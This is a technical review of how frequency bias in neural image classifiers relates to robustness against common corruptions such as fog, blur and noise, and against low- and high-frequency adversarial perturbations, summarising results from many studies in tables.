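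In *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, Chan, Ong and Tan (2022) rank all 19 corruptions in the full version of CIFAR-10-C on a different index, where higher values mean more low-frequency content. Fog scores highest at 12.9, followed by changes in colour saturation at 12.3 and contrast at 12.1. Motion blur scores 10.6, Gaussian blur 7.8, glass blur 7.0 and Gaussian noise 3.6.

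### Filtering, noise training and adversarial training

Yin and colleagues compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with three that rely more on low frequencies. The first had a low-pass filter at its input that passed up to 7 cycles per image along each axis. The second was trained on images with added Gaussian noise, and the third was trained adversarially. The table shows accuracy averaged over five levels of corruption severity.

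| Test images | Ordinary | Low-pass front end | Gaussian-noise training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 92.4% | 93.7% | 87.3% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 74.5% | 92.3% | 82.8% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 87.7% | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 89.3% | 79.1% | 82.1% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 81.9% | 71.9% | 72.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 69.2% | 57.0% | 77.0% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 83.0% | 82.9% | 81.0% |

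The filter helped much more with blur than with noise. Blur mostly removes detail that the filter would remove anyway, so sharp and blurred images look similar after filtering. White noise also affects low frequencies, and the filter lets through 22% of its energy. Training on noise works better than filtering against noise because the network can also learn to cope with the part that a filter would let through.

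The average gain depends on which corruptions the benchmark includes. The filter raised accuracy by an average of 10.7 percentage points across the eight types of noise and blur, but by only 0.1 points across the other seven types. Glass blur accounts for more than a third of the total improvement. On a benchmark of only fog, contrast and brightness changes, the filter would have lowered accuracy by 8.7 points.

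Whether adversarial training helps overall also depends on the summary score. It raised average accuracy, but its mean corruption error was 108, worse than the ordinary network's 100. Mean corruption error averages the ratios of the adversarially trained network's error to the ordinary network's, so it gives great weight to corruptions that the ordinary network handles well. Under fog, for example, adversarial training raised the error from 10.0% to 27.4%, a ratio of 2.7.

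On ImageNet, the low-pass filter kept frequencies up to 22 cycles per image along each axis, and its average benefit was much smaller. Yin and colleagues also tested a high-pass front end.

| Test images | Ordinary | Low-pass front end | Gaussian-noise training | High-pass front end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2% | 70.8% | 74.3% | 75.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9% | 49.0% | 69.6% | 39.8% |
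| Glass blur | 41.9% | 60.0% | 52.2% | 34.6% |
| JPEG compression | 66.3% | 56.9% | 70.0% | 63.9% |
| Fog | 57.2% | 40.3% | 47.4% | 64.6% |
| Contrast | 44.5% | 34.7% | 35.8% | 49.1% |
| Average of 12 corruptions | 50.9% | 52.4% | 57.4% | 47.9% |

The low-pass filter lowered accuracy by 17 points under fog but only 5 on clean images, so a general loss of accuracy can't explain the result. The high-pass filter had the opposite effect, raising accuracy under fog and contrast corruptions and lowering it under noise and blur. It removed only the mean brightness and gratings that are exactly horizontal or vertical, which make up less than 1% of the coefficients. Fog brightens a picture, so removing the mean brightness may account for much of the gain. On CIFAR-10, a similar high-pass filter lowered accuracy on every corruption, but by much less under fog (2 points) than under glass blur (9 points).

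### Changing the preference directly

Filters and noise training change more than a network's frequency preference. Chan and colleagues tried to change that preference directly by adding their index, computed on the Fourier amplitudes of the input gradient, to the training loss. A positive weight pushes the network towards low frequencies and a negative weight pushes it towards high ones. They combined each version with single-step (FGSM) adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

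| Test images | Pushed towards high frequencies | No frequency term | Pushed towards low frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 83.2% | 84.8% | 79.9% |
| Fog | 67.2% | 63.0% | 56.6% |
| Contrast | 50.9% | 44.1% | 42.0% |
| Glass blur | 66.3% | 70.2% | 73.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 62.9% | 69.4% | 76.6% |

Accuracy changes in the direction the trade-off predicts in every corrupted row, but two problems weaken this evidence. First, without the frequency term, training suffered catastrophic overfitting, and the network's accuracy under PGD was 0.01%. The low-frequency term prevented the overfitting and raised accuracy under PGD to 46.3%. The low-frequency network's results on corrupted images closely resemble those of a network trained with PGD, which scored 56.4% under fog and 75.2% under Gaussian noise, so successful adversarial training could explain the right-hand column. Second, comparing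 the other two columns avoids that problem, but their results varied by about 4 points under fog and 5 to 7 under Gaussian noise, roughly as much as the differences between them.

The low-frequency term had a milder effect without adversarial training. Accuracy rose from 48.7% to 54.3% under Gaussian noise and from 50.2% to 55.1% under glass blur. It fell from 75.1% to 73.5% under reduced contrast and barely changed on clean and foggy images. A slight shift towards low frequencies can therefore bring some of the gains with little loss of accuracy elsewhere. Chan and colleagues report that larger weights on the term worsened overall performance.

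### Why fog-like noise doesn't prepare a network for fog

Yin and colleagues tested whether training on low-frequency noise helps with fog, as it should if a corruption's frequency were all that mattered. To make this "fog noise", they measured how strongly fog changes images at each frequency on average, then added random noise with the same average strength at every frequency to the training images.

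This lowered the network's accuracy on benchmark fog from 96.1% to 90.9% at the mildest level and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the strongest. Yet the network had become more robust to single low-frequency gratings, so lower sensitivity to coarse changes doesn't guarantee robustness to fog.

Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore fine detail more easily than coarse structure because low frequencies dominate natural images. Fog noise also differs from fog in ways that average amplitudes don't capture. The benchmark's fog adds a cloud-like pattern and rescales the result, which lowers the original picture's contrast. Fog noise doesn't change that contrast, and it darkens some pictures while brightening others. Its gratings have random phases, so they don't line up to form banks of fog.

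Fine-tuning on images with altered contrast, a different low-frequency change, does help. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021) fine-tuned a network this way. Its accuracy improved under fog, frost and brightness changes, and its error on clean images stayed at 11.8%. It also improved on some kinds of noise but got worse on blur. Altered contrast resembles part of what fog does to a picture, which may be why it works where fog noise fails.

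### Varied augmentation

Training on many kinds of altered images can reduce the trade-off. Yin and colleagues tested this with AutoAugment, a mixture of image transformations that Ekin Cubuk and colleagues had selected automatically to raise accuracy on clean images. Yin's group left out the brightness and contrast operations because the benchmark tests those changes.

On CIFAR-10, AutoAugment raised clean accuracy to 96.9% and average accuracy on corrupted images to 86.1%, with a mean corruption error of 64. Accuracy rose to 94.6% under fog, 95.3% under reduced contrast and 76.2% under glass blur. It fell only under pixelation, from 73.2% to 70.7%. On ImageNet, AutoAugment raised average accuracy on corrupted images from 50.9% to 58.8%, and accuracy under fog from 57.2% to 65.3%.

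The contrast result may overstate how well the network handles unfamiliar changes, because AutoAugment's other operations include histogram equalisation, which also alters contrast. Yin and colleagues also found some frequencies at which the network was less robust than the ordinary network.

In another experiment, Yin and colleagues trained each network on all the corruptions they could apply during training except the one they tested it on. This raised accuracy on Gaussian blur from 72.7% to 94.5%, probably because the training set included other blurs. Accuracy on fog rose only from 90.0% to 90.6%, despite the variety of corruptions in training.

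### Combining networks with different preferences

Another approach is to train one network for high-frequency corruptions and another for low-frequency ones, then average their predicted probabilities. Saikia and colleagues fine-tuned the first network on noisy and blurred images and the second on images with altered contrast. They also trained both networks with AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each image.

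The first network was trained with an added penalty on the sum of absolute differences between neighbouring values in its first layer's feature maps. The penalty makes these maps smoother, so noise disturbs them less. On its own, the penalty improved robustness to high-frequency corruptions but made the network worse on clean images and on images with fog or altered contrast or brightness.

The table compares pairs of ResNet-18 networks on 100 ImageNet classes. It shows error rates, so lower is better.

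| Fine-tuning of the two networks | Clean error | Error on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 39.1% |
| Noise, blur and contrast for both | 11.0% | 29.0% |
| Noise and blur for one, contrast for the other | 11.4% | 28.4% |
| The same split, with the smoothness penalty | 11.7% | 25.9% |

Specialisation contributed little. Fine-tuning both networks on all three changes reduced the error by 10.1 points, and splitting the changes between them reduced it by only another 0.6. The smoothness penalty reduced it by 2.5 more. The penalty lowered clean accuracy only slightly because the second network, which didn't have it, could make up for much of the drop.

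The method also worked with ResNet-50 networks on the full ImageNet dataset. Saikia and colleagues compared their specialised pair of networks with a pair trained with AugMix and DeepAugment, which alters images by passing them through distorted image-processing networks. The specialised pair reduced clean error from 24.0% to 22.7% and mean corruption error from 51.9 to 47.9, on a scale where an early network called AlexNet scores 100. Its error was lower under Gaussian noise (36 compared with 43) and reduced contrast (35 compared with 46), no lower under fog, and higher under motion blur (56 compared with 49) and zoom blur (66 compared with 61).

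For comparison, they list an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with a clean error of 46.2% and a mean corruption error of 94.0, while a normally trained ResNet-50 has 23.9% and 76.7. The adversarially trained network's corruption error under fog was 118, worse than AlexNet's. Li and colleagues also found that adversarially trained networks do poorly on corrupted ImageNet images.

The specialised pair also had a lower error than the unspecialised pair on objects cropped from traffic photographs taken in real fog and snow. The error fell from 19.0% to 17.7% in fog and from 13.5% to 10.6% in snow. But when Saikia and colleagues used the networks to locate objects in whole scenes, the specialised pair did slightly worse than the unspecialised one in fog.

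### Results from 2025 and 2026

The trade-off still appears in small networks. In *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs*, Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an added loss term that penalized differences between the first three convolutional layers' responses to each image and to a low-pass filtered copy. Average accuracy under blur rose from 70.9% to 72.8%, but accuracy fell from 70.8% to 68.8% under fog and from 53.8% to 52.6% under reduced contrast. Average accuracy over all corruptions rose only from 68.3% to 68.6%.

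Accuracy under noise also fell, from 51.5% to 49.6%, which a simple low-frequency account wouldn't predict. Nearly all the drop came from impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. A second network in the comparison, with layers modelled on inhibition in the visual cortex, gained 14 points under noise and lost 6 under fog.

Newer architectures and training methods have improved corruption robustness without targeting a frequency band. Yang and colleagues report a mean corruption error on ImageNet-C of 76.7 for an ordinary ResNet-50, 66.5 for one with a modern training recipe, and 53.6 for ConvNeXt-base, a larger and more recent convolutional network. Their own method, which favours filters whose responses change little when an image is corrupted, reduced ConvNeXt-base's error to 50.7 but also lowered its clean accuracy from 84.0% to 82.9%. Saikia and colleagues' pair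 of ResNet-50 networks had a lower error, 47.9, but they had been trained on noise, blur and contrast changes similar to those in the test.

Familiarity with the test corruptions is a bigger problem for models trained on images from the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that such images already include blur, noise and compression. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore show only that a model can handle corruptions it saw in training. *LAION-C* introduces a benchmark of six artificial distortions, such as replacing parts of an image with small pictures of similar colour, and tests 58 vision models and 19 people on it. The best models matched or beat the best people overall.

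One large model in that study classified 99.8% of undistorted images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 88.2% when a distortion brightened and darkened alternate blocks of the image, and to 24.6% when unrelated patches covered parts of the image. Changes in brightness over large areas therefore don't seem to be this model's main weakness. The comparison is rough, because the distortions aren't equally severe and the blocks also have sharp edges.

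*DINOv3* (2025), which describes a large vision model trained without labels, reports the best ImageNet-C robustness among the models it compares. But large-scale training doesn't always remove a strong dependence on low frequencies. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks in which texture matters more than shape, such as classifying tissue samples, fabrics and types of ground. ResNet-50 networks trained from scratch relied mostly on a few of the lowest frequencies, even though higher ones were more informative. Mild fog reduced their accuracy by as much as 70%, while mild blur had little effect.

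Removing the lowest frequencies from both training and test images raised accuracy by up to 10% on clean images and up to 40% on foggy ones. The researchers filtered the test images after adding the fog, which removed some of the fog, so the gain on foggy images doesn't come only from a change in what the network learned. The gain on clean images is better evidence that relying on low frequencies was harmful in these tasks.

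Şirin and colleagues then tested three large pretrained models on classifying types of ground, training only a final linear layer. Removing the lowest frequencies improved DINOv2 by up to 1.5% on clean images and 4% on corrupted ones. Removing the first few frequency bands left DINOv3 about as accurate but sharply reduced CLIP's accuracy. CLIP's drop seems to conflict with the finding in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* that CLIP relies heavily on middle and high frequencies. The two studies used different tasks and probes, and the frequencies a model relies on may depend on both.

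Fog is sometimes less damaging than noise or blur. Camouflaged-object detectors need fine detail to find outlines that blend into the background. In *COD10K-C* (2026), four such detectors kept 97% of their clean-image score under fog, but Gaussian noise lowered one detector's score from 0.734 to 0.566, and motion blur lowered it more than noise did.

*Response Wide Shut?* (2025) found that models that process images and text are fairly robust to many common corruptions but more affected by noise, blur and snow. According to a summary in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Tu and colleagues studied 84 CLIP models and found that sensitivity to blur depends strongly on the architecture of the image encoder.

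These results don't show whether the trade-off persists in large models, because the studies compare finished models that differ in data, size and training. Testing this would require changing one model's frequency preference while keeping everything else fixed. The benchmarks can also hide differences. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that many test questions get almost the same answers with or without corruption, and that mild corruption sometimes even raises accuracy.

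## Low-frequency attacks and the effect of dataset and architecture

Both low-frequency and high-frequency perturbations can fool networks, although many early defences assumed that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency noise. A network that ignores fine detail is therefore still vulnerable. The frequencies that do the most harm depend on the dataset, the architecture and the training method.

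### Coarse perturbations against an ordinary network

In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) looked for the smallest perturbations that would fool an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, then confined the perturbation to smaller and smaller squares of the lowest discrete cosine transform coefficients. The table converts their average squared errors into L2 norms.

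| Coefficients allowed per colour channel | Finest pattern (cycles per image, approximate) | Images fooled | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 (all) | 112 | 100% | 2.0 |
| 28 × 28 | 14 | 100% | 3.2 |
| 14 × 14 | 7 | 95.5% | 4.9 |
| 7 × 7 | 3 | 56.0% | 4.8 |

Perturbations restricted to the lowest-frequency 1/64 of coefficients fooled the network on every image. They were only about 1.6 times as large as unrestricted ones, and Guo and colleagues describe them as imperceptible. For comparison, the usual ImageNet L∞ budget of 4/255 allows an L2 norm of up to about 6.1.

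If the network were equally sensitive to every coefficient, an attacker limited to 1 in 64 of them would need a perturbation √64 = 8 times as large. The actual factor is 1.6, which in a linear approximation means that these coefficients hold about 40% of the power in the network's input gradient. A filter that removed all the other coefficients would therefore make the same network only about 1.6 times as hard to fool.

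Similarly, random low-frequency noise changed the network's predictions more often than white noise of the same L2 norm. It changed them most often when it filled roughly the 28 × 28 square.

Low-frequency perturbations also got past JPEG compression and coarser rounding of colour values, two defences that remove fine variation. A black-box attack that searched the whole spectrum made no progress against either defence. The same attack succeeded without any information about the defence when Guo and colleagues confined it to low frequencies. However, the perturbations had an average L2 norm of about 12, twice what a budget of 4/255 allows.

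### Coarse perturbations against defended networks

A smaller search space can make an attack more efficient, regardless of frequency. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) separates the effect of frequency from that of search space size by comparing attacks confined to equal numbers of low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequency coefficients. The low-frequency attack was the most successful of the four in every setting, so the size of the search space can't explain its advantage.

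They attacked an ordinary ImageNet network, an adversarially trained one, and the top four defences from a 2017 competition. Each of those defences adds a preprocessing step, such as a denoiser or a smoothing filter, to adversarially trained networks. The defended networks looked much more robust than the ordinary one under unrestricted attacks, but they were about as vulnerable as the ordinary one to low-frequency attacks, against which the preprocessing gave almost no extra protection.

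An unrestricted attacker can also use every low-frequency perturbation within the budget, so restricting an attack to low frequencies can help only when the unrestricted search misses a more harmful perturbation. The results above therefore don't show that low-frequency perturbations are always the most harmful. An untargeted attack with full knowledge of the adversarially trained network and ten iterations gained nothing from the restriction. The restriction helped when the attack had only one iteration, or when it had to overcome a preprocessing step or a network unknown to the attacker.

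The restriction weakened white-box attacks on the ordinary network and didn't help perturbations transfer to it from other ordinary networks. The mostly low-frequency perturbations in *Latent Transfer Attack* do transfer well between architectures. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the defences had reduced vulnerability mainly outside the low frequencies. They leave open whether low-frequency robustness is inherently difficult or whether adversarial training had rarely sampled such perturbations.

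They found a different pattern on CIFAR-10, where they attacked the PGD-trained network from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* with a budget of 8/255. The network misclassifies 12.9% of images without any attack. This rose to 54.6% under an unrestricted attack, 37.0% when the attack could change only the lowest 8 × 8 frequency coefficients, and 26.5% when it could change only the lowest 4 × 4. Both restrictions weakened the attack, but changing just 16 of the 1,024 coefficients in each channel was enough to double the error rate.

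Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to the small size of CIFAR-10 images, which limits how varied their frequency spectrum can be. Training could also explain it. The ImageNet defences used an early form of adversarial training with single-step attacks, while the CIFAR-10 network was trained against multi-step PGD, which may have covered the low frequencies better.

Sharma and colleagues also suggest that a network relying on low frequencies might resist *imperceptible* perturbations without adversarial training, because people could see the low-frequency perturbations at a budget of 16/255, though they could still recognise the objects. The ResNet-50 results weaken this argument, since coarse perturbations fooled that network at sizes people couldn't see. Maiya and colleagues also found low-frequency perturbations imperceptible on ImageNet and TinyImageNet.

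### Differences between datasets

Much of the evidence that perturbations are high-frequency comes from CIFAR-10. Maiya and colleagues measured how strongly each frequency in a perturbation affected a network's highest class score, averaged over the validation images. In ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, the strongest effects were at high frequencies, and adversarial training shifted them lower. In ordinary ImageNet and TinyImageNet networks, they were already at low to middle frequencies, and adversarial training concentrated them further.

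Attacks on one frequency at a time gave a similar result. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks did more damage to the ordinary network, and low-frequency attacks did more damage to the adversarially trained one. On the other two datasets, adversarial training improved robustness across the spectrum without reversing the trend.

The datasets also differ in how much useful information their low frequencies carry. Maiya and colleagues trained networks on images with 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies deleted at random, then tested them on complete images. Accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Deleting most of the highest quarter had little or no effect except on CIFAR-10.

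Part of the contrast could come from the units of frequency. This study uses the 64 frequencies of an 8 × 8 block of pixels, as in JPEG, so they are fixed in cycles per pixel, not cycles per image. But Maiya and colleagues saw similar behaviour after shrinking the ImageNet and TinyImageNet pictures, so image size isn't the whole explanation. They also saw it with VGG-16 networks and L2 attacks.

The classes in a dataset seem to affect whether low or high frequencies do more harm. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* compared ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have images of the same size and similar statistics but different numbers of classes. It filtered the PGD perturbations for each network, keeping either the low frequencies or an equal number of high ones, and added them to clean images. The high-frequency part did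 more harm on CIFAR-10, and the low-frequency part did more harm on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. This fits the margin argument, in which fragility depends on the features that separate the classes and not on spatial frequency alone.

### Matching outputs on full and filtered images

If datasets differ in this way, the same low-frequency constraint should help on some and fail on others. Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, tested this with a loss that ties a network's outputs on full images to its outputs on filtered ones:

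L = L_CE + λ₁‖f(x) − f(x_low)‖² + λ₂‖f(x) − f(x_high)‖²

Here, L_CE is cross-entropy and f(x) is the list of class scores before the network converts them to probabilities. The image x_low contains only frequencies up to a chosen cut-off along each axis, while x_high contains only those outside a central square of the spectrum. The size of that square is set separately from the cut-off. Setting λ₂ to zero gives the low-frequency version, which penalises a network if removing fine detail changes its scores.

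They trained networks on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers, also 32 pixels wide) and a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The table shows the best accuracy they obtained under PGD with an L∞ budget of 0.03, slightly less than 8/255.

| Dataset | Low-frequency term only | Both terms |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 41% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 12% |
| Ten-class ImageNet | 0% | 36% |

The cut-off mattered on SVHN, where the low-frequency term gave 41% with a cut-off of 6 cycles per image and 0% with a cut-off of 10. On CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet subset, both the low-frequency term and the high-frequency term on its own gave 0% at every cut-off.

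Bernhard and colleagues attribute the difference to which frequencies carry the useful information in each dataset. An ordinary SVHN network remained fairly accurate on low-pass images and was insensitive to high-frequency gratings. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network used information from across the spectrum and was sensitive to both low and high frequencies. On SVHN, the low-frequency term therefore strengthened a reliance on low frequencies that ordinary training already produced. As a check, they used the low-frequency term to train CIFAR-10 networks on images with the fine detail already removed, and accuracy under attack rose from 0% to as much as 11%.

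The linear classifier used earlier suggests why the low-frequency term alone leaves a network vulnerable to fine perturbations. Fine gratings are faint in photographs, so removing them barely changes the score even if they have large weights. The term therefore does little to reduce those weights, and an attacker can still exploit them.

The two-term version helped more on the datasets whose information spans the frequency spectrum. Bernhard and colleagues think it favours features that are useful at both ends of the spectrum, and that most of these are robust. In the best setting for each dataset, the two filtered images shared a middle band (20 to 40 cycles per image on the ImageNet subset). The successful constraint therefore required similar scores even when the coarsest structure was missing, rather than only favouring coarse structure.

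They then combined each version with adversarial training. The table gives results for the setting with the highest accuracy under PGD in each case, listing clean accuracy first.

| Added term | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84%, then 55% | 93%, then 54% |
| Low-frequency | 79%, then 60% | 90%, then 61% |
| High-frequency | 84%, then 60% | 80%, then 58% |
| Both | 80%, then 61% | 92%, then 66% |

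On CIFAR-10, the high-frequency term matched the low-frequency term under attack without losing any clean accuracy. Bernhard and colleagues suggest that adversarial training already makes a network favour low frequencies, so encouraging this further helps less. A constraint that works alone may therefore be the wrong one to combine with adversarial training. They followed standard checks for masked gradients, but they measured accuracy under PGD, and a stronger attack could lower it.

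### Networks trained only on coarse structure

Training on low-pass filtered images is a more direct way to make a network rely on low frequencies. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* trained ResNet-18 networks this way, using a filter that kept a 16 × 16 square of the spectrum, or frequencies up to about 8 cycles per image. The table shows the networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10.

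| Test images | Ordinary training | Low-pass training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 square only | 17.9% | 45.3% | 57.8% |
| 16 × 16 square only | 46.7% | 91.5% | 78.6% |
| Complete | 94.4% | 92.0% | 82.0% |
| Complete, under PGD at 8/255 | 0.0% | 0.05% | 51.7% |

The network trained on low-pass images barely used fine detail, since adding it to the test images hardly changed its accuracy. PGD still fooled the network almost every time, with perturbations that had shifted towards low frequencies. Results on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet were similar. Accuracy under attack was 0% on both datasets after low-pass training, compared with 27.8% and 23.3% after adversarial training.

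Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *A Fourier Perspective of Feature Extraction and Adversarial Robustness*, extended this kind of test to ImageNet. They trained MobileNet networks from scratch on images containing a single band of frequencies. With bands 15 cycles per image wide, the networks reached more than 50% accuracy on every band up to 120 cycles per image, even though people found the images hard to recognise. Much of the information about the classes is therefore repeated across the spectrum, so a network does not need to use all of it.

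They then attacked these networks with F-PGD, a version of PGD they restricted to chosen frequencies. A network trained only on frequencies up to 15 cycles per image had 58.6% clean accuracy, which fell to 0.3% under an attack restricted to the same frequencies. An ordinary network, tested on complete images, kept 17.5% accuracy under an attack on that band. The comparison favours the ordinary network because it can still use detail outside the attacked band, but it shows that coarse features aren't necessarily robust.

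The low-frequency network also scored 0.0% when the attack used only frequencies above 15 cycles per image. Its training images contained no fine patterns, so training had not discouraged it from responding to them. Bernhard and colleagues, however, found that CIFAR-10 networks became less sensitive to high-frequency noise after training on low-pass images. The results may differ because their tests added one grating at a time, while F-PGD optimises a combination of thousands.

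### Conflicting coarse and fine evidence

Zhang, Luo and colleagues also examined what happens when coarse and fine parts of an image indicate different classes. Among several similar spider species in ImageNet, both a MobileNet and a Swin transformer assigned low-pass images to one species, then switched to the correct one as finer frequencies were added.

Some images could be classified from their low frequencies alone. After an adversarial attack on such an image, the network often still classified the low-pass version correctly, but it misclassified the full image because the attack had disturbed the high-frequency features. Attacks on high frequencies hardly affected the coarse features, while attacks on low frequencies disturbed features at every scale.

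This may explain why blurring an image can undo an attack that wasn't designed to withstand blurring. It also explains how a network can have fairly stable low-frequency features without being robust. Zhang, Luo and colleagues conclude that these features don't help while high-frequency ones dominate the network's decision, and leave open whether reducing sensitivity to high frequencies would solve the problem.

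### Convolutional networks and transformers

*Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* traced fine-grained adversarial perturbations partly to small shared filters, and found coarser perturbations in vision transformers. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* tested which frequencies make attacks work by passing clean and adversarial images through a circular low-pass filter and gradually raising the cut-off.

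For ordinary convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy on adversarial images first rose to about 40% and then fell to zero as the filter let through more detail. At low cut-offs, these networks did about equally well on clean and adversarial images. For transformers, clean and adversarial accuracy already differed by 10 to 20 percentage points at low cut-offs, and adversarial accuracy began to fall sooner, so the damage seems to start at lower frequencies. The paper found the same pattern on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and with four attacks, including AutoAttack.

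Filtering the whole image makes the low-frequency part of this comparison hard to interpret. An ordinary ResNet-18 classified only 17.9% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly from an 8 × 8 square of the spectrum, so a perturbation within that square could lower its accuracy by at most 17.9 points. A small gap may therefore occur because the network can't recognise heavily filtered images, not because coarse perturbations are harmless to it.

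A second test avoids this problem by combining the low frequencies of an adversarial image with the high frequencies of the clean original, or the reverse. Middle and high frequencies accounted for most of the attack's effect on an ordinary ResNet-18, while low and middle frequencies accounted for most of it on an adversarially trained one. The study used this test to compare training methods, so it provides stronger evidence about training than about transformers.

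Kim, Kim and Lee (2022) provide better evidence on architecture in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*. They attacked ImageNet networks by changing an image's pixel values, the amplitudes of its gratings or the phases of its gratings, and compared attacks that degraded the image equally. Changing pixels worked best against ResNets, while changing phases worked best against the ViT and Swin transformers.

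Shifting the phase of a grating with amplitude A by an angle φ changes the grating by 2A · sin(φ/2). In photographs, coarse (low-frequency) gratings have larger amplitudes than fine ones, so the same phase shift changes them more. Phase attacks should therefore work well against networks that are sensitive to coarse structure. But when Kim and colleagues attacked the phases, the changes to the image were still concentrated at high frequencies for ResNet-50 and at low frequencies for the transformers.

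They also confined the phase attack to a single frequency band. Attacking only the highest frequencies worked better than attacking all of them on ResNet-50, but worked worst on a ViT. The unrestricted attack could have made the same changes as the restricted one, so the ResNet-50 result shows that its search hadn't found the most damaging changes.

Neither transformers nor ResNets were more robust overall. When attacks were strong enough to succeed often, transformers were at least as robust as ResNets to pixel changes but more vulnerable to changes in amplitude and phase. With very small changes, some transformers were about as robust as ResNets to amplitude and phase attacks. One transformer, DeiT-S, behaved more like a ResNet throughout. It had learned partly by imitating a convolutional network, and a version trained without this imitation was more vulnerable to phase attacks, like the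 other transformers. Training can therefore change a frequency preference that seems to come from the architecture.

### How far definitions explain the disagreements

The studies agree that ordinary networks are vulnerable to both low-frequency and high-frequency attacks. *Same Answer, Different Representations* also found this in models that process images and text, where low-frequency, high-frequency and unrestricted PGD attacks were all highly effective at 8/255.

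These studies seem to disagree about ordinary convolutional networks on ImageNet. Maiya and colleagues found that the vulnerable frequencies are low to middle, Kim and colleagues found mostly high-frequency changes, and Zhang, Luo and colleagues found that attacks on the lowest band did the least damage. The next table shows some of the F-PGD results for an ordinary network, with the approximate number of Fourier coefficients in each band.

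| Band attacked (cycles per image) | Coefficients in the band | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 700 | 17.5% |
| 15–30 | 2,100 | 4.8% |
| 45–60 | 4,900 | 5.1% |
| 90–105 | 9,200 | 3.9% |

The highest band in the table gives an attacker 13 times as many coefficients as the lowest, but leaves accuracy only 14 points lower. Per coefficient, the low frequencies may well be more vulnerable. The ResNet-50 results from Guo and colleagues also suggest this. If the coarsest 1 in 64 coefficients hold 40% of the gradient's power, each holds on average about 40 times as much as a coefficient elsewhere, but most of the power still lies outside them. A map of individual coefficients would then show power concentrated at low frequencies, while totals over broad bands could show more power at high frequencies.

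"Low" also refers to very different ranges across studies. In Maiya and colleagues' block-based numbering, the lower half of the frequencies extends to roughly 0.3 or 0.4 cycles per pixel, depending on the direction of the stripes. On a 224-pixel image, that is about 70 to 100 cycles per image, which would count as high in most of the other studies. Leakage from the sign step in L∞ attacks adds to the confusion. Zhang, Luo and colleagues also built a version of F-PGD without that step.

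The same perturbations can be described differently depending on how many times an image is split into frequency bands. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) repeatedly split images into lower and higher bands using wavelets, which are short, localised waves. After one split, the perturbations seemed to be in the high band, but after further splits they seemed to be mainly in "high-frequency components of low-frequency bands". The paper measured how similar the clean and adversarial images were in each band, so a small change counts for more where the original image has little energy.

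The dataset and the architecture both seem to affect which frequencies a network is vulnerable to, so differences in definitions don't explain all the variation in results. One study found the reversal between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 using the same filters, attack and architecture on images of the same size. Kim and colleagues likewise used the same attacks, images and frequency bands for ResNets and transformers. Most of their transformers were first trained on a larger version of ImageNet, but they report similar trends among networks that were all trained on the standard version.

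## Whether low-frequency reliance causes robustness

If low-frequency reliance makes a network robust, training a network to rely on low frequencies should make it harder to fool. The choice of band matters in such a test because people seem to recognise objects mainly from a narrow band of middle frequencies, and some methods meant to favour low frequencies also leave part of that band intact.

### The human channel

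Subramanian and colleagues used critical-band masking to find how much noise people and networks tolerate in each octave. Fourteen people each sorted 1,100 photographs into 16 categories, with no time limit. They were most sensitive to noise centred at 28 and 56 cycles per image. The fitted human channel is centred at 39.6 cycles per image and is 1.00 octave wide, so it runs from about 28 to 56. Earlier experiments had found a similar channel for recognising letters.

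The channels of the 76 networks ranged from 2.3 octaves wide in a vision transformer to 6.0 in an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Coarse and fine noise that people can ignore therefore disturbs networks.

The estimated width of the human channel, 1.00 octave, is imprecise because the peak of the fitted curve lies between two of the tested frequencies. The curve has a height of 4, falls to 2 at both 28 and 56 cycles per image, and is almost zero at the other five frequencies. A curve with a height of 3 and a width of 1.3 octaves would pass through the same two points and still be close to zero at the other five. Fitting each person's results separately gave an average width of 1.43 octaves, which is still narrower than any network's channel.

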